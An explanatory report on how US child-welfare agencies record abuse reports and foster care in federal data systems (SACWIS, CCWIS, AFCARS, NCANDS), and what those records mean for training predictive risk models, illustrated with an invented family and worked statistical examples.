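# Federal child-welfare data systems as the basis for predictive risk models in the United States

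## How a report of child abuse becomes a database record

Child-welfare agencies in the United States keep computer records of the families they deal with, including who called about a child, what a caseworker found, and where the child went to live. Since 1993, federal law has offered states matching money for the systems that hold these records, first under the name SACWIS (Statewide Automated Child Welfare Information System) and since 2016 under a more flexible standard, CCWIS (Comprehensive Child Welfare Information System). States send extracts from these records to national databases. The National Child Abuse and Neglect Data System (NCANDS) covers reports of maltreatment that agencies responded to. The Adoption and Foster Care Analysis and Reporting System (AFCARS) covers adoptions and children in foster care. The smaller National Youth in Transition Database (NYTD) tracks older foster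 youth.

Agencies and researchers later also used the records to train predictive risk models, which are statistical or machine-learning models that score a case from information the agency already holds. When a call comes in, for example, a model might estimate how likely the child is to enter foster care within two years.

### The steps of a case

States have the main public responsibility for protecting children, and each writes its own definitions of abuse and neglect, building on a federal minimum. Procedures differ by state, but the order of events is much the same.

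A case usually begins with a call to a hotline. Anyone may call, and state laws oblige most professionals who work with children to do so. Teachers, police officers, doctors and other professionals made 70.9 percent of the reports that agencies accepted in fiscal 2023, according to the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025), the annual federal compilation of NCANDS data. A hotline worker decides whether the agency will respond. The worker screens the report in if it meets the state's criteria, and otherwise screens it out, perhaps because the caller gave too little information or described something that the law does not count as maltreatment. (Federal publications call every such contact a "referral" and keep the word "report" for those screened in.)

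According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blog analysis of federal figures, agencies received an estimated 4.365 million hotline reports in fiscal 2024 and screened in 47.1 percent of them, down from 57.6 percent in 2017. Screening rates vary widely between states. In 2023 Alabama screened in 26,397 reports and listed only 341 as screened out, while South Dakota screened in 2,618 and screened out 12,630. Differences between families can hardly explain a gap of that size, so the two states must be counting or filtering calls differently.

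After a report is screened in, a caseworker contacts the family, within hours if the danger seems urgent and within days if not. In an investigation, the caseworker interviews the child, the parents and people who know them, and then makes a finding. Substantiation is the finding that the evidence meets the state's legal standard for maltreatment. That standard also varies. The Children's Bureau lists 38 jurisdictions that require a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), while others require "credible" or "reasonable" evidence or probable cause. New York recently moved from "some credible evidence" to a preponderance, so newer substantiated reports in its database met a stricter standard than older ones.

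Some states handle lower-risk reports through an alternative response, in which the caseworker assesses what the family needs and makes no finding about maltreatment. Of the children who received an investigation or an alternative response in fiscal 2024, counted once for each report, 15.8 percent were classified as "victims" under the federal definition, 56.2 percent had an unsubstantiated finding and 13.9 percent had an alternative response. Most of the rest were children, such as siblings, who were not the subject of an allegation.

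The next step depends on the caseworker's view of future risk, the services available and sometimes a court. The Kansas Office of the Child Advocate's *How the Child Welfare System Works*, which reproduces a federal factsheet, describes the usual process. The agency may close a low-risk case or refer the family to local services. If the risk is higher, it offers services in the home and can ask a juvenile court to order them if the parents refuse. Removal, which means taking the child from home into foster care, requires a judge's approval. A caseworker can remove a child in immediate danger before a judge affirms the decision, but in other cases the judge must order the removal first. The agency places the child with relatives, with a foster family or in a group home. The court should hold a hearing on the child's long-term plan within 12 months of the child entering foster care and every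 12 months after that.

Removal is much rarer than investigation. The Congressional Research Service's *Child Welfare* (2026) reports that 3.0 million children were the subject of an investigation or other response in fiscal 2024, and roughly 175,000 entered foster care in fiscal 2025. Of the 169,900 who left care in fiscal 2025, 52 percent went back to their parents or to live informally with a relative, and 36 percent left through adoption or legal guardianship. Another 9 percent aged out, meaning they reached adulthood in care.

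In most of the country a state agency does all this work. Counties do it under state supervision in nine states: California, Colorado, Minnesota, New York, North Carolina, North Dakota, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Virginia. (The Children's Bureau also counts Wyoming, making ten.) Nevada and Wisconsin divide the job between state and counties. These eleven states had 33 percent of the country's foster children in 2023, according to the National Association of Counties paper *County Policy Priorities for Transforming the Child Welfare System* (2026). Counties there provide part of the required match for federal funds, and their agencies generally have considerable authority over how they work. One state's data file can therefore combine records from many agencies with different practices.

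### One family in the records

The Carters are an invented family: Dana, her seven-year-old daughter Maya, and her two-year-old son Leo. In October 2024 Maya's teacher calls the hotline. Maya has come to school hungry several times and says she looks after her brother in the evenings. The hotline worker types up the call, picks "neglect" from a list of allegations, and screens the report out.

In May 2025 a hospital doctor calls because Leo has swallowed some of Dana's pills. Another hotline worker screens this report in. The investigator does not think Leo can safely go home, places him with a foster family, and gets a judge's approval two days later. Maya goes to stay with her father. The investigator writes several pages about the home and the interviews, ticks "drug abuse" and "inadequate housing" as risk factors for the caregiver, and on June 20 enters a finding of substantiated neglect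 for Leo. Maya also gets an entry, "no alleged maltreatment", because this state requires a response to every child in the household. Leo returns to his mother the following April.

A caseworker records an investigation in case notes and coded fields. Case notes are free text. Coded fields hold dates, numbers and choices from a fixed list, such as ticked boxes and findings. The national files contain the coded fields but not the case notes.

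| Event | In the state system | In NCANDS | In AFCARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's call, October 2024 | Caller, allegation, decision, written account of the call | One more in the state's total of screened-out reports | Nothing |
| Doctor's call and investigation, May–June 2025 | All coded fields, case notes, log of visits | One record each for Leo and Maya: dates, type of caller, allegation, finding, risk factors | Nothing |
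| Leo's removal and placement | Coded fields, court papers, notes on why this foster home | Foster care listed among the services after the report | Removal date, reasons, placement |
| Leo's return home, April 2026 | Date, reason, notes on the decision | Nothing | Date and reason for leaving care |

Local caseworkers enter the data. GAO's *Child Welfare* (2003), a review by Congress's audit office, describes the Statewide Automated Child Welfare Information System (SACWIS) as an electronic case file from which states send only some of the data to the federal government. For the National Child Abuse and Neglect Data System (NCANDS), each state writes rules that translate its own codes into the federal ones, then builds a Child File with one record for each child in each report. A report enters the file only once it has a finding, and it goes into the file for the fiscal year of that finding.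 If an investigation continues past September 30, the end of the fiscal year, its records go into the next year's file.

The *Specifications for Creating the Child File*, the instructions to states, require only a handful of fields for a complete file, including identifiers for the report and the child, the dates of the report and the finding, and the type of maltreatment. The file also has a field for the child's AFCARS number, which lets an analyst connect Leo's investigation to his time in foster care. The *AFCARS Foster Care File Codebook* is a guide to the older version of the AFCARS file from NDACAN, the national archive that supplies the file to researchers. It lists the date and manner of removal, the reasons for it and the number of placements. It also lists a separate "transaction date", which is when somebody entered the removal in the computer.

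Little of the teacher's call remains in the national files, and nothing there connects it to Maya, so an analyst who has only those files would take the doctor's call for the family's first. Some states omit far more. Pennsylvania handles less serious neglect under a separate heading, General Protective Services, and does not send those reports to NCANDS. Child Welfare Monitor puts their number at 176,496 in calendar 2024, compared with 41,070 reports in the category that the state does send. Several states also leave alternative-response programmes out of their NCANDS submissions.

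### What a predictive risk model does with the entries

Developers usually choose an outcome and use past cases to find what predicts it, according to *A Systematic Review of Sophisticated Predictive and Prescriptive Analytics in Child Welfare* (Hall, Sage and colleagues, 2023). The recorded outcome is called the label, and the recorded information used to predict it is called the features. If the label is removal within two years of a hotline report, the features have to come from what the agency knew when the call arrived, because a later record, such as a foster-care placement entered the following week, would reveal the outcome.

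In one common type of model, logistic regression, each feature carries a weight. Suppose that a model has three features, each worth 1 if true and 0 if not, with invented weights:

z = −3.0 + 0.5 × (earlier call in the past year) + 0.7 × (child under three) + 0.4 × (caller is medical staff)

The estimated chance of removal is 1 / (1 + e^−z). In training, a computer adjusts the weights until the estimates fit the recorded outcomes of thousands of past cases as closely as possible. Developers then test the model on cases held out of training, because a model can fit the quirks of its training data and do badly on new cases. Real models may use hundreds of features, and many use decision trees or neural networks instead of a simple sum.

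When the doctor calls about Leo, all three features are true, so z is −1.4 and the estimated chance of removal is about 20 percent. If the model has no access to the teacher's call, z falls to −1.9 and the estimate for the same family falls to 13 percent.

The label is also missing for some reports. Nobody investigated the teacher's allegation, so there is no record of what an investigator would have found. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when an outcome is visible only for cases in which the agency made a certain decision.

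Developers usually report a model's accuracy as its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. For example, suppose a model scored five past cases. The two that ended in removal scored 18 and 9, and the three that did not scored 12, 6 and 3. Of the six possible pairs of a removal and a non-removal, the model ranks all but one correctly (9 against 12), so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

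Hall and colleagues follow a common convention in rating an AUC of 0.9 or more as excellent, 0.8 to 0.9 as good, 0.7 to 0.8 as fair and anything lower as poor. They caution against comparing these ratings between models that predict different outcomes. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would leave it unchanged but make the model's estimates of risk badly wrong.

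Even when a model has a good AUC, most of the families it flags may not have the outcome. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 reports end in removal and the agency flags the 180 with the highest scores. With an AUC of about 0.8, the flagged reports might include 30 of the 50 removals. The other 150 flagged reports, five out of six, would be false alarms.

### Paper risk-assessment forms

Scoring families for risk is older than machine learning. Until the 1980s, agencies relied mainly on lists of warning signs that experts had agreed on. Researchers then began to derive risk factors statistically from past cases. Hall and colleagues trace this approach to a 1984 study that predicted repeated physical abuse within two years with 74 percent accuracy. The best-known tools that use it are the Structured Decision Making checklists, which a caseworker completes for each family. The caseworker answers a fixed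 set of questions about, for example, earlier reports or the age of the youngest child, then adds up the points to find the risk level. Many agencies now fill in these forms on a screen, but the method is the same as on paper.

Most agencies still use manual tools, according to *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the Administration for Children and Families, the federal agency that oversees child-welfare funding. The brief argues that predictive risk models should replace them because the forms take a long time, are prone to human error and predict poorly. Hall and colleagues cite studies in which statistically derived forms were more consistent and accurate than expert checklists or unaided judgement. These claims are compatible, because a form can be more accurate than a caseworker's judgement and still predict poorly.

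The most important difference for the data is that a predictive risk model uses whatever is already in the case-management system, while a worker filling in a form answers questions written to measure risk. Using existing records saves the worker time and lets the model use far more information than any form could collect, but the data still contain the human judgement that ACF criticises in the forms. Dana's drug use is in the data because one investigator ticked a box. If a busier colleague had left it blank, the model would have treated the Carters as a family with no recorded drug use.

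Agencies made these entries to manage their cases, meet federal reporting rules and claim federal money. It is an empirical question whether a model trained on them can identify which children are in danger or only reflect how agencies have tended to act.

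## What federal rules and money made states record: SACWIS and its successor

Few states had a well-developed computer system for child welfare in the early 1990s. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF) called most existing state systems "under-developed" when it published the first SACWIS rule in the Federal Register (1993). New Jersey was still using more than 40 separate systems when GAO surveyed the states in late 2002.

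Congress ordered a national collection of foster-care data in 1986, but ACF did not issue the rules for it until December 1993, on the same day as the SACWIS rule. States that built a case-management system after that date therefore knew from the start which data the federal government wanted from it.

### The 1993 offer

The money came from section 13713 of the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act, which became law in August 1993. The federal government would pay 75 percent of what a state spent on planning, designing, building and installing a statewide system, including the hardware. It would pay 50 percent of the cost of running the system, the usual rate for administrative costs. For a system that cost $10 million to build, the higher rate cut the state's share from $5 million to $2.5 million.

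Congress originally limited the 75 percent rate to three years so that states would act quickly. According to ACF's *About SACWIS*, an overview for the public, Congress later added a fourth year, and the rate for building new systems fell to 50 percent after fiscal 1997. States did not have to accept the funding, but one that accepted it and then abandoned the project could have to repay whatever it had received above the 50 percent rate.

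The act set four conditions. The system had to produce the data for AFCARS, the national foster-care file. It had to link, "to the extent practicable", to the state's data on child abuse and neglect and to its data on eligibility for cash welfare. The federal government also had to judge that the system was likely to make the state's programmes more efficient, economical and effective.

ACF read "practicable" as a question of cost and capability. A state could do without a link if the other system could not exchange data, or if the link would cost more than looking up data by hand and entering it twice. But ACF expected most states to go further and put abuse investigations into the same system as foster care, because investigators collect much of the information that foster-care workers need later. This mattered for later modelling because a model that predicts removal from a hotline call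 needs records of both the call and the removal, and some way to connect them.

ACF added a stricter condition in guidance issued in February 1995. A SACWIS "must operate uniformly as a single system throughout the State", as ACF later worded it on its training slides. Every public or private worker who managed cases had to use the system and could not use any other case-management software. ACF expected them to enter everything, so that the system would hold the state's "official case record".

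Congress also let states claim the cost of the system for all foster and adopted children, including those who didn't qualify for federal foster-care payments. To qualify, children must meet certain tests, one of which depends on eligibility for cash welfare. Without this provision, a state would have recovered less money for a system that included ineligible children, and might have kept their records elsewhere.

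### Required and optional functions

The 1993 rule listed eight things that every system had to do:

- collect and check the AFCARS data, and send them to the federal government
- exchange data with the systems for cash welfare, child abuse and neglect, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and child support, unless the state showed that this was impracticable
- keep information on every child in foster care, including the child's location and the goal of the placement
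- handle referrals, register clients and record the evaluation of what services they need
- determine eligibility for foster care, adoption assistance and independent-living programmes
- support the assessment of cases
- monitor case plans, reviews and payments
- keep the information confidential and secure

The system also had to let staff review case files for accuracy and completeness. Five other functions were optional: managing service providers and contracts, tracking court proceedings, managing staff workloads, verifying licences, and "risk analysis". After reading 22 letters of comment, ACF changed only one cross-reference in the final rule, which it published in the Federal Register (1995).

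A state had to show that the benefits of any optional function it included justified the cost, and ACF could withhold approval if they did not. It did not have to explain leaving a function out. This arrangement was unhelpful to anyone who would later want richer data. Congress had insisted on economy because computer systems for other welfare programmes had been enormously expensive.

The rule is worded generally and does not specify what a caseworker would find on the screen. ACF's *SACWIS Review Guide* (2008), the questionnaire that states filled in before a federal review, is much more specific, with 88 numbered requirements, some mandatory and some optional.

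| Part of the case | Mandatory | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline call | The contact, the people involved and how they are related, the screening result | Calls with no specific allegation |
| Investigation | The decision | Information collected during the investigation, including contacts |
| Risk | The assessment of risk factors | An automated calculation of the level of risk |
| Services | The services the family needs, the case plan | The type, length and frequency of services |
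| Courts | Rulings that affect federal funding | The outcomes of all petitions, hearings and trials |
| Money | Eligibility decisions, payments to providers | Estimated and actual costs of services |
| Results | The AFCARS data | Measures of how well programmes work |

These requirements called for a field for the investigator's decision but not for the evidence behind it. A system had to support payments to a counsellor but did not have to record how often the counsellor saw the family. Models can learn only from recorded data, and the federal minimum emphasised decisions and payments.

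The federal requirements were only a minimum, and many states built more. By 2003, for example, 32 of the 46 states that told GAO they were developing or operating a SACWIS had at least part of an optional workload-management function. Once ACF approved funding for an optional function, it became mandatory for that state.

One commenter on the 1993 rule objected that its quality checks dealt with the agency's procedures and gave little attention to what happened to children and families. ACF replied in the Federal Register that states were free to measure outcomes and that it encouraged them to do so, but it did not require it. Developers of predictive risk models have mostly had to take their labels from the agency's own actions, such as a removal or a new investigation, partly because the systems had to record those actions.

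### Ten years of building

By May 2003, 47 states were developing or operating a SACWIS. (GAO counts the District of Columbia as a state.) Only five had a complete system, meaning that it had been through a federal review and that every planned function was in place or covered by an accepted correction plan. Another 24 systems were working statewide but still had to finish the review or resolve other problems. Nine were partly working, two were under construction, and seven were still being planned.

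States reported spending about $2.4 billion, of which $1.3 billion was federal money. The true federal total is unknown, because until 1999 states claimed the running costs as part of their general administrative expenses for foster care.

Thirty-one states said they were behind their own deadlines. Among the 26 that gave a figure, the median delay was two and a half years, and the delays ranged from two months in Virginia to eight years in Connecticut. Many states did not apply for money or start work until 1996 or 1997, and most were still building their systems when the 75 percent rate ended.

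GAO's survey suggests several reasons. Of the 46 states, 42 had at least some trouble getting state funds approved, 41 had trouble reaching agreement within the agency, and 40 had trouble fitting the system to the way caseworkers worked. States also struggled to find contractors who understood both software and child welfare.

The requirement for one uniform system was especially hard to meet where counties run child welfare. In New York, commissioners from New York City and five large counties disliked the design so much that they asked the state to stop. The state reassessed the project, set up working groups to get the counties' agreement, and hired a contractor to monitor development. New York had also tried to save effort by adapting software from another state, but that state ran child welfare centrally, so the software needed extensive changes.

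North Carolina cancelled its project because it could not get its 100 counties to agree on a design. By then it had received about $9.6 million in federal development money, and it had to negotiate how much to give back. Pennsylvania tried to introduce its system in 2000 but found that the software could not do everything required of a SACWIS. It was shutting the system down in 2003, after receiving about $9.7 million. It considered letting each county run its own system, but decided to design a new SACWIS.

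An incomplete SACWIS could still collect a lot of data. California received federal approval in 1995 and had a fully functional case-management component by 1998, according to CDSS, the state's Department of Social Services. Its SACWIS remained unfinished because other required components were missing. Modellers therefore need to know when caseworkers began using each part of the system. In 2003, 38 of GAO's 46 states had at least a partly working function for child-protection work such as screening and investigation, but only 28 had one for foster-care payments. A state's investigation records may therefore go back several years further than its payment records.

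### Rhode Island's alert

Some states also programmed their systems to respond to the records. Rhode Island's SACWIS counted the abuse or neglect reports that named the same alleged perpetrator. When a third report arrived within one year, the system sent the caseworker an alert to start an investigation, regardless of the findings on the first two.

In its 1993 Federal Register notice, ACF suggested that the optional "risk analysis" function might include rule-based automation or an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists. It said such a program could not replace a caseworker's decision in the field, but could save time by showing how other experts would proceed.

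Rhode Island's alert was much simpler than the models that came later. Officials chose the threshold of three reports in a year instead of deriving it from past cases. Anyone could see why the alert had gone off. The drawback was a sharp cut-off, because a third report after eleven months set off the alert but one after thirteen months did not.

Even this simple rule required a database that could recognise the same adult in separate reports, store the date of each report, and keep reports that the agency had not substantiated. The rule also changed the data that came afterwards. In a model trained on Rhode Island's records to predict which reports lead to an investigation, a third report within a year would be a strong predictor, partly because of the alert itself.

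### What modellers got from the design

A modeller benefits most from being able to follow one person through the whole state's records. The 1993 rule requires only that the system register clients, and does not mention a person identifier. The 2008 guide adds a search for earlier incidents involving the same people. A statewide database would normally handle both registration and searching by giving each person a number.

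The invented Carter family from the previous section illustrates this. When the doctor calls about Leo in May 2025, the hotline worker searches for Dana, finds the teacher's call from the previous October, and attaches the new report to her record. The system has the earlier call, even though the agency screened it out, because the agency had to record calls and screening results. If the first worker had typed "Karter", the second might have found nothing and created a second record for Dana. A model would then have left out the earlier call and given the family too low a score.

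Even with a SACWIS, such searches did not always cover the whole state. Federal reviewers found that caseworkers using one system could not see information from other counties. Another state kept some foster children's records in a separate juvenile-justice system and merged the two sets of data for its AFCARS report. ACF accepted this arrangement and declared the SACWIS complete.

The search also cannot find records the state has deleted. The guide includes questions about how long each system keeps information, how the state expunges unsubstantiated allegations, and whether an alleged perpetrator can request expungement. Two families with the same past could therefore have different records because they live in different states.

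Modellers also need dates, to keep later information out of the features. ACF wanted systems to keep current and historical information "in logical sequence". CFRC, a research centre at the University of Illinois, describes the tables in that state's system in its *SACWIS Data Dictionary*. Even the table that lists the possible types of address ("residence", "school" and so on) has a start date and an end date for each entry, and the ID number of the worker who created it.

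The date of an event often differs from the date it was entered. GAO describes one state that designed its system for caseworkers to record events as they happened, with no way to add them later. In practice, caseworkers saw families first and entered the information afterwards, so the state had to redesign the system. When a system accepts late entries, a modeller has to check when each one was made. If Leo's investigator visits on May 12 but doesn't enter Dana's drug use until May 30, a model that scores the case on May 15 should not have that information, even if the record is dated May 12.

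Payment and eligibility fields are also useful because foster parents and service providers want to be paid on time and are likely to complain if an entry is missing. Supervisors in Iowa told GAO that caseworkers tended to start with the data that payments depended on. Officials in 36 of the 46 states rated their SACWIS very or extremely effective at getting payments to foster families on time, while officials in 25 gave it that rating for reducing abuse and neglect. These ratings are officials' opinions of their own projects, not measurements.

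The links to other programmes have a similar practical purpose. An agency needs to know whether a child qualifies for Medicaid, or whether a parent who lives elsewhere should be paying child support. A predictive model can use the same information as a feature. This information is most detailed for families who use public programmes, because a family with private insurance and no need for welfare leaves no entries in those systems. A model could therefore have a long history for a poor family and almost none for a richer one with the same problems at home.

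### CCWIS: modules and data quality

By 2015, ACF considered the single comprehensive system a problem. When it proposed a replacement in the Federal Register, ACF explained that child-welfare practice had changed and could vary within a state, making it hard for one system to support all of it. ACF published the final rule for the replacement, CCWIS, in the Federal Register (2016) on June 2, 2016.

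CCWIS lets a state build its system in modules. A state could replace its hotline software first and its foster-care payment software two years later, or reuse a module from elsewhere. CCWIS dropped the long federal list of functions, according to *Understanding the CCWIS Final Rule*, a guide from the software vendor Casebook. States choose which functions to automate, though they must still cover certain core ones, including case management, eligibility and federal reporting. ACF sets requirements for the design of new software. Counties may follow different procedures as long as the data are complete, timely, accurate and consistent.

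The rule also sets requirements for data exchanges, the standing links through which two systems send information to each other. These matter more when a single program no longer holds everything. If a county records visits in its own software, for example, the state needs a common date format and a reliable way to match children's records.

The biggest change for modellers is in how ACF judges a system. According to ACF, SACWIS reviewers marked each function on a list as conforming, conditionally conforming or nonconforming. A field for a parent's drug use could satisfy such a review even if most caseworkers left it blank. Under CCWIS, each state must have a plan for monitoring and improving data quality, and must review that quality every two years. If states do this well, they will know much more about which fields are reliable enough to use in a model.

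### Why the old databases remain

Progress on CCWIS has been slow. *Child Welfare Technology System Implementation Shows Minimal Progress*, a brief by federal officials (Adams, Inman and colleagues, 2026), counted 75 projects as of February 28, 2026: 41 new CCWIS builds and 34 "transitional" projects, which keep an older system going until its replacement is ready. Only about 10 percent of the new builds, or roughly four, were fully operational. Idaho finished first, a little over three years after declaring its project, and Arizona second, after more than six. Virginia declared a project in 2016 and was still developing it.

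These figures somewhat understate what caseworkers can already use. A project counts as fully operational only after ACF has approved a document confirming that every planned function works statewide, and several states are using new systems with some modules unfinished. The 2003 count of five complete systems had a similar limitation. Even so, only a handful of states had finished their planned systems ten years after each of the two programmes began.

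Spending shows the same pattern. States had claimed $2.28 billion for CCWIS and transitional projects since 2016, including both the federal and state shares. Transitional projects accounted for $1.95 billion of this, or 85 percent, and new builds for $331 million. The imbalance is partly due to timing, because the old systems were already running in 2016, whereas many new projects started recently and 15 states had not yet claimed anything for theirs. New builds account for 43 percent of the budgets ACF has approved, which are a better guide to eventual cost.

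The funding rules also make it easy to keep an old system. The federal government pays half the cost of running a transitional system and of building a new one, and a state can claim both at once. States have no firm deadline for switching off the old system. Adams and colleagues argue that this weakens the incentive to finish the replacement.

A state would pay much more if it left the federal scheme altogether. For software that does not meet the CCWIS requirements, the federal share is 50 percent multiplied by the proportion of the state's foster-care and adoption cases that qualify for federal funding. That proportion averages 34 percent, so the federal government would pay about 17 percent of the cost.

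Many agencies therefore still keep their case histories in databases designed under the SACWIS rules. In most states, a developer who trains a model today on ten years of cases will be using fields chosen in the 1990s or 2000s to satisfy those rules. The quality reviews that came with CCWIS can improve new records, but they cannot recover information that investigators never recorded.

A state that moves to a new system also has to convert its old records. Adams and colleagues list poorly documented legacy systems and the amount of data among the reasons that projects take so long. In a state where counties run child welfare, each county may have a different old system to convert. Some information may be lost in the conversion. Dana Carter's investigator ticked a box for "inadequate housing". If the new system has separate boxes for overcrowding, disrepair and homelessness, the state cannot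 tell which one applies to Dana without checking the case notes.

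## What the three national files contain: AFCARS, NCANDS and NYTD

Congress required each of the three national files in a separate law, and each file covers a different part of a child's contact with the child-welfare agency.

| | NCANDS Child File | AFCARS foster-care file | NYTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row | One child in one report | One child in foster care during the period | One young person during the period |
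| Who has a row | Children in reports that got an investigation or alternative response | Children whose placement and care are the agency's responsibility | Youth who receive independent-living services; foster youth in the survey |
| Who has none | Children in screened-out reports | Children who stay at home or move informally to relatives | Younger foster children |
| Period | Year to September 30, by date of finding | Six months | Six months |
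| First data | 1990 | 1995 | 2010 |
| Compulsory | No, but a condition of some federal grants | Yes | Yes for states; youth can refuse the survey |

### AFCARS: foster care and adoption

Before AFCARS, national figures on foster care came from the Voluntary Cooperative Information System (VCIS). The American Public Welfare Association, an organisation of state welfare agencies, compiled it with federal money for the years 1982 to 1994. States took part voluntarily and sent totals instead of records on individual children. GAO describes the results as inconsistent. Totals also rule out most analysis of what happens to children over time. If a state reported 4,000 infants entering care and 3,000 adoptions, nobody could tell how many of those infants were later adopted.

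The 1986 law that replaced VCIS called for a compulsory system and set a 1988 deadline for its rules, which ACF missed by five years. States began reporting in 1995 and had to send 66 data elements on each child in foster care and 37 on each adoption. The foster-care elements include the child's age, race and disabilities, dates of removal, current placement, long-term plan, foster parents, sources of funding, and the date and reason for leaving care.

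Caseworkers can give several reasons for removing a child. According to *State-level Data for Understanding Child Welfare in the United States* (2026), a guide from the research organisation Child Trends, the most common reasons in fiscal 2025 were neglect (64 percent of children entering care) and parental substance abuse (36 percent). Inadequate housing and physical abuse each applied to 13 percent.

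According to ACF's summary of the rules, AFCARS covers state agencies and, since 2012, tribes that run their own federally funded foster-care programmes. Leo Carter, the invented two-year-old from the first section, has an AFCARS record because the agency placed him with a foster family. His sister Maya has no record because she went to stay with her father. A developer cannot build a model that predicts removal from AFCARS alone, because it has no records of children who stayed at home for comparison. It is better suited to predicting what happens after a removal, such as how long a child stays in care.

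Reporting is compulsory, but the government has had trouble enforcing it. Between 1998 and 2001, states that missed certain reporting standards faced financial penalties. Twelve states appealed, and the government rescinded the penalties in January 2002. The law still requires penalties. According to the Administration for Children and Families' *Adoption and Foster Care Analysis and Reporting System* (2024), the current rules call for data that are complete, on time and internally consistent. Wrong entries can pass these tests if they do not contradict each other.

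States also have a financial reason to report every child. GAO notes that the government uses the number of adoptions in AFCARS to calculate incentive payments, and the number of foster children to divide money for services to older youth.

### How a snapshot loses placements

Under the 1993 rules, each six-month AFCARS file described a child's situation on the last day of the period, or on the day the child left care if that came first. Each child's row also gave the dates of the first and latest removals, the total number of removals, and the number of placements since the latest removal, but it did not list the individual placements.

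Suppose that Leo moves several times:

| Date | Where Leo goes |
|---|---|
| May 12, 2025 | Emergency foster home |
| May 20, 2025 | Second foster home |
| July 8, 2025 | Grandmother |
| September 2, 2025 | Third foster home |
| April 10, 2026 | Home to his mother |

In the 1993 format, Leo's row for the period ending September 30 would list a removal date of May 12, a placement count of four, and a current placement in a non-relative foster home that began on September 2. It would omit his eight weeks with his grandmother, so a child who had lived in four non-relative foster homes could have an identical row. The next row, for the period ending March 31, would repeat the same entries.

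Short stays are the most likely to be missing from the data. Suppose a placement lasts *d* days, ends in a move to another placement, and is equally likely to start on any day of the year. The chance that it includes the last day of a six-month period is about *d*/182, or 1 if it lasts longer than 182 days. For Leo's 56 days with his grandmother, the chance is about 31 percent.

This can badly distort a comparison of placement types. If 50 of 100 placements with relatives break down after 56 days and the other 50 last more than six months, the snapshots would include about 15 of the short placements and all the long ones. Short placements would make up less than a quarter of the placements in the data, although they are half of all placements. A model trained on this data would overestimate the stability of placements with relatives.

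Similarly, if a child entered care four times, the row would show four removals but not the dates of the second and third.

### The rewrites of 2016 and 2020

The Administration for Children and Families (ACF) tried for more than a decade to replace the 1993 format. It published a proposed rewrite in the Federal Register (2008), but the old rules were still in force when it issued a final rule in December 2016. That rule added many elements and brought back financial penalties. ACF postponed it in August 2018, according to the agency's list of rules, *Regulatory Actions*, and never put it into effect. A new rule in May 2020 dropped some of the 2016 elements and simplified others.

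The 2020 rule took effect on October 1, 2022. States now report each child's history of removals, placements and exits instead of only the latest situation. Leo's state would have to send a date and a type for each of his four placements, including the one with his grandmother. For stays that had begun before the change, ACF asked only for the dates of removal and exit and the reason for exit. States still had trouble finding this information for children who had been in care for many years.

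The first files under the new rule were due in May 2023, and most states' files did not comply. Some lacked the required history, and others still used the 1993 format. By December 2024 most states had submitted compliant files, but ACF acknowledged that a majority had needed more than four years to make the change.

Outside researchers have gained little from this so far. Child Trends notes that the publicly available files leave out the new elements, so a researcher still cannot see where Leo lived in July. The files also changed format with the fiscal 2022 data, and the new "AB" files give slightly different estimates from the older annual files. An apparent change between 2021 and 2022 could therefore come from the new format rather than a change in foster care.

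### New data on Native American children

Much of the detail that ACF cut in 2020 concerned the Indian Child Welfare Act (ICWA), a 1978 law on the removal and placement of Native American children. ICWA requires an agency, for example, to notify the child's tribe and make "active efforts" to keep the family together, and it gives preference to relatives and tribal homes when a child needs a placement. AFCARS now includes only a few entries on these protections, such as whether the state asked if the child was covered and whether the tribe received legal notice.

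In December 2024 ACF issued a rule that requires much more data, including whether a court found that the agency had made active efforts, whether anyone asked to transfer the case to a tribal court, and how the placement relates to the law's order of preference. Of the 81 comments on the proposal, 75 supported it. Two states objected that reviewers could judge compliance better by reading individual cases.

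Seven states said they would have to add fields to their systems because the information was in case notes or court orders. ACF agreed that this would make reporting slower and more expensive, but thought the data were worth collecting anyway. It turned down requests for more elements, partly because caseworkers would have had to find the answers in court orders and perhaps transcripts.

States had already struggled with the simpler questions. Seven reported making no inquiries about whether children were covered by the law. Fourteen reported that it applied to none of their children, although some of these states have federally recognised tribes.

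In *Proposed Information Collection Activity; Adoption and Foster Care Analysis and Reporting System* (2026), a March notice, ACF estimates that the average time a state needs for each six-month file would rise from 8,538 to 9,036 hours, or about 6 percent. At roughly 1,000 working hours per person in six months, the new total equals nine full-time employees, about half an employee more than before. The notice gives the number of added elements as 62, while the rule gives 49.

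The National Indian Child Welfare Association (NICWA, 2026) defended the new elements in a reply dated May 28. It argued that any properly documented case file should already contain the information, and that states must complete most of the elements only for children covered by the law. Native children make up at least 5 percent of the foster-care population in only eight states. In most of the others, the main cost would be setting up the fields. But NICWA had also heard that some states were struggling to get timely technical help from the Children's Bureau.

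The rule remains in place. According to NICWA's *Native Child and Family Policy* (2026), an October update, ACF has said it will implement the rule in full, leave the ICWA elements unchanged, and issue guidance soon. States must start collecting the data on October 1, 2028, and the first files are due by May 15, 2029.

Even then, the data will be of limited use for modelling. Nearly all the new elements apply only to children who enter care after the start date, so a blank may mean only that the child entered earlier. ACF has also said it will release a child's tribal membership or ICWA status only to the child's tribe.

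### NCANDS: reports of maltreatment

In 1988, Congress amended the Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act to require a national system for data on child abuse and neglect. States began sending data voluntarily in 1990. Amendments in 1996 made reporting certain data a condition of grants under the act. Federal publications still describe participation as voluntary, but a state that stopped reporting could lose grant money.

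At first, states could send either totals or records on individual children. In 2001, 39 states and the District of Columbia sent child-level records and the other 11 states sent totals, according to GAO. A national model of individual cases therefore cannot cover every state back to 1990. By fiscal 2022, all 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico were submitting child-level records in a Child File, according to the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2022*. They also submitted an Agency File, which contains statewide totals, including the number of screened-out reports.

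Each report about a child gets its own row, so an analyst counting children has to remove the duplicates. The Children's Bureau's *National Child Abuse and Neglect Data System (NCANDS) Child File, FFY 2024* (2026), which describes the newest data set, lists demographic details of the children and the perpetrators in addition to the entries shown for Leo.

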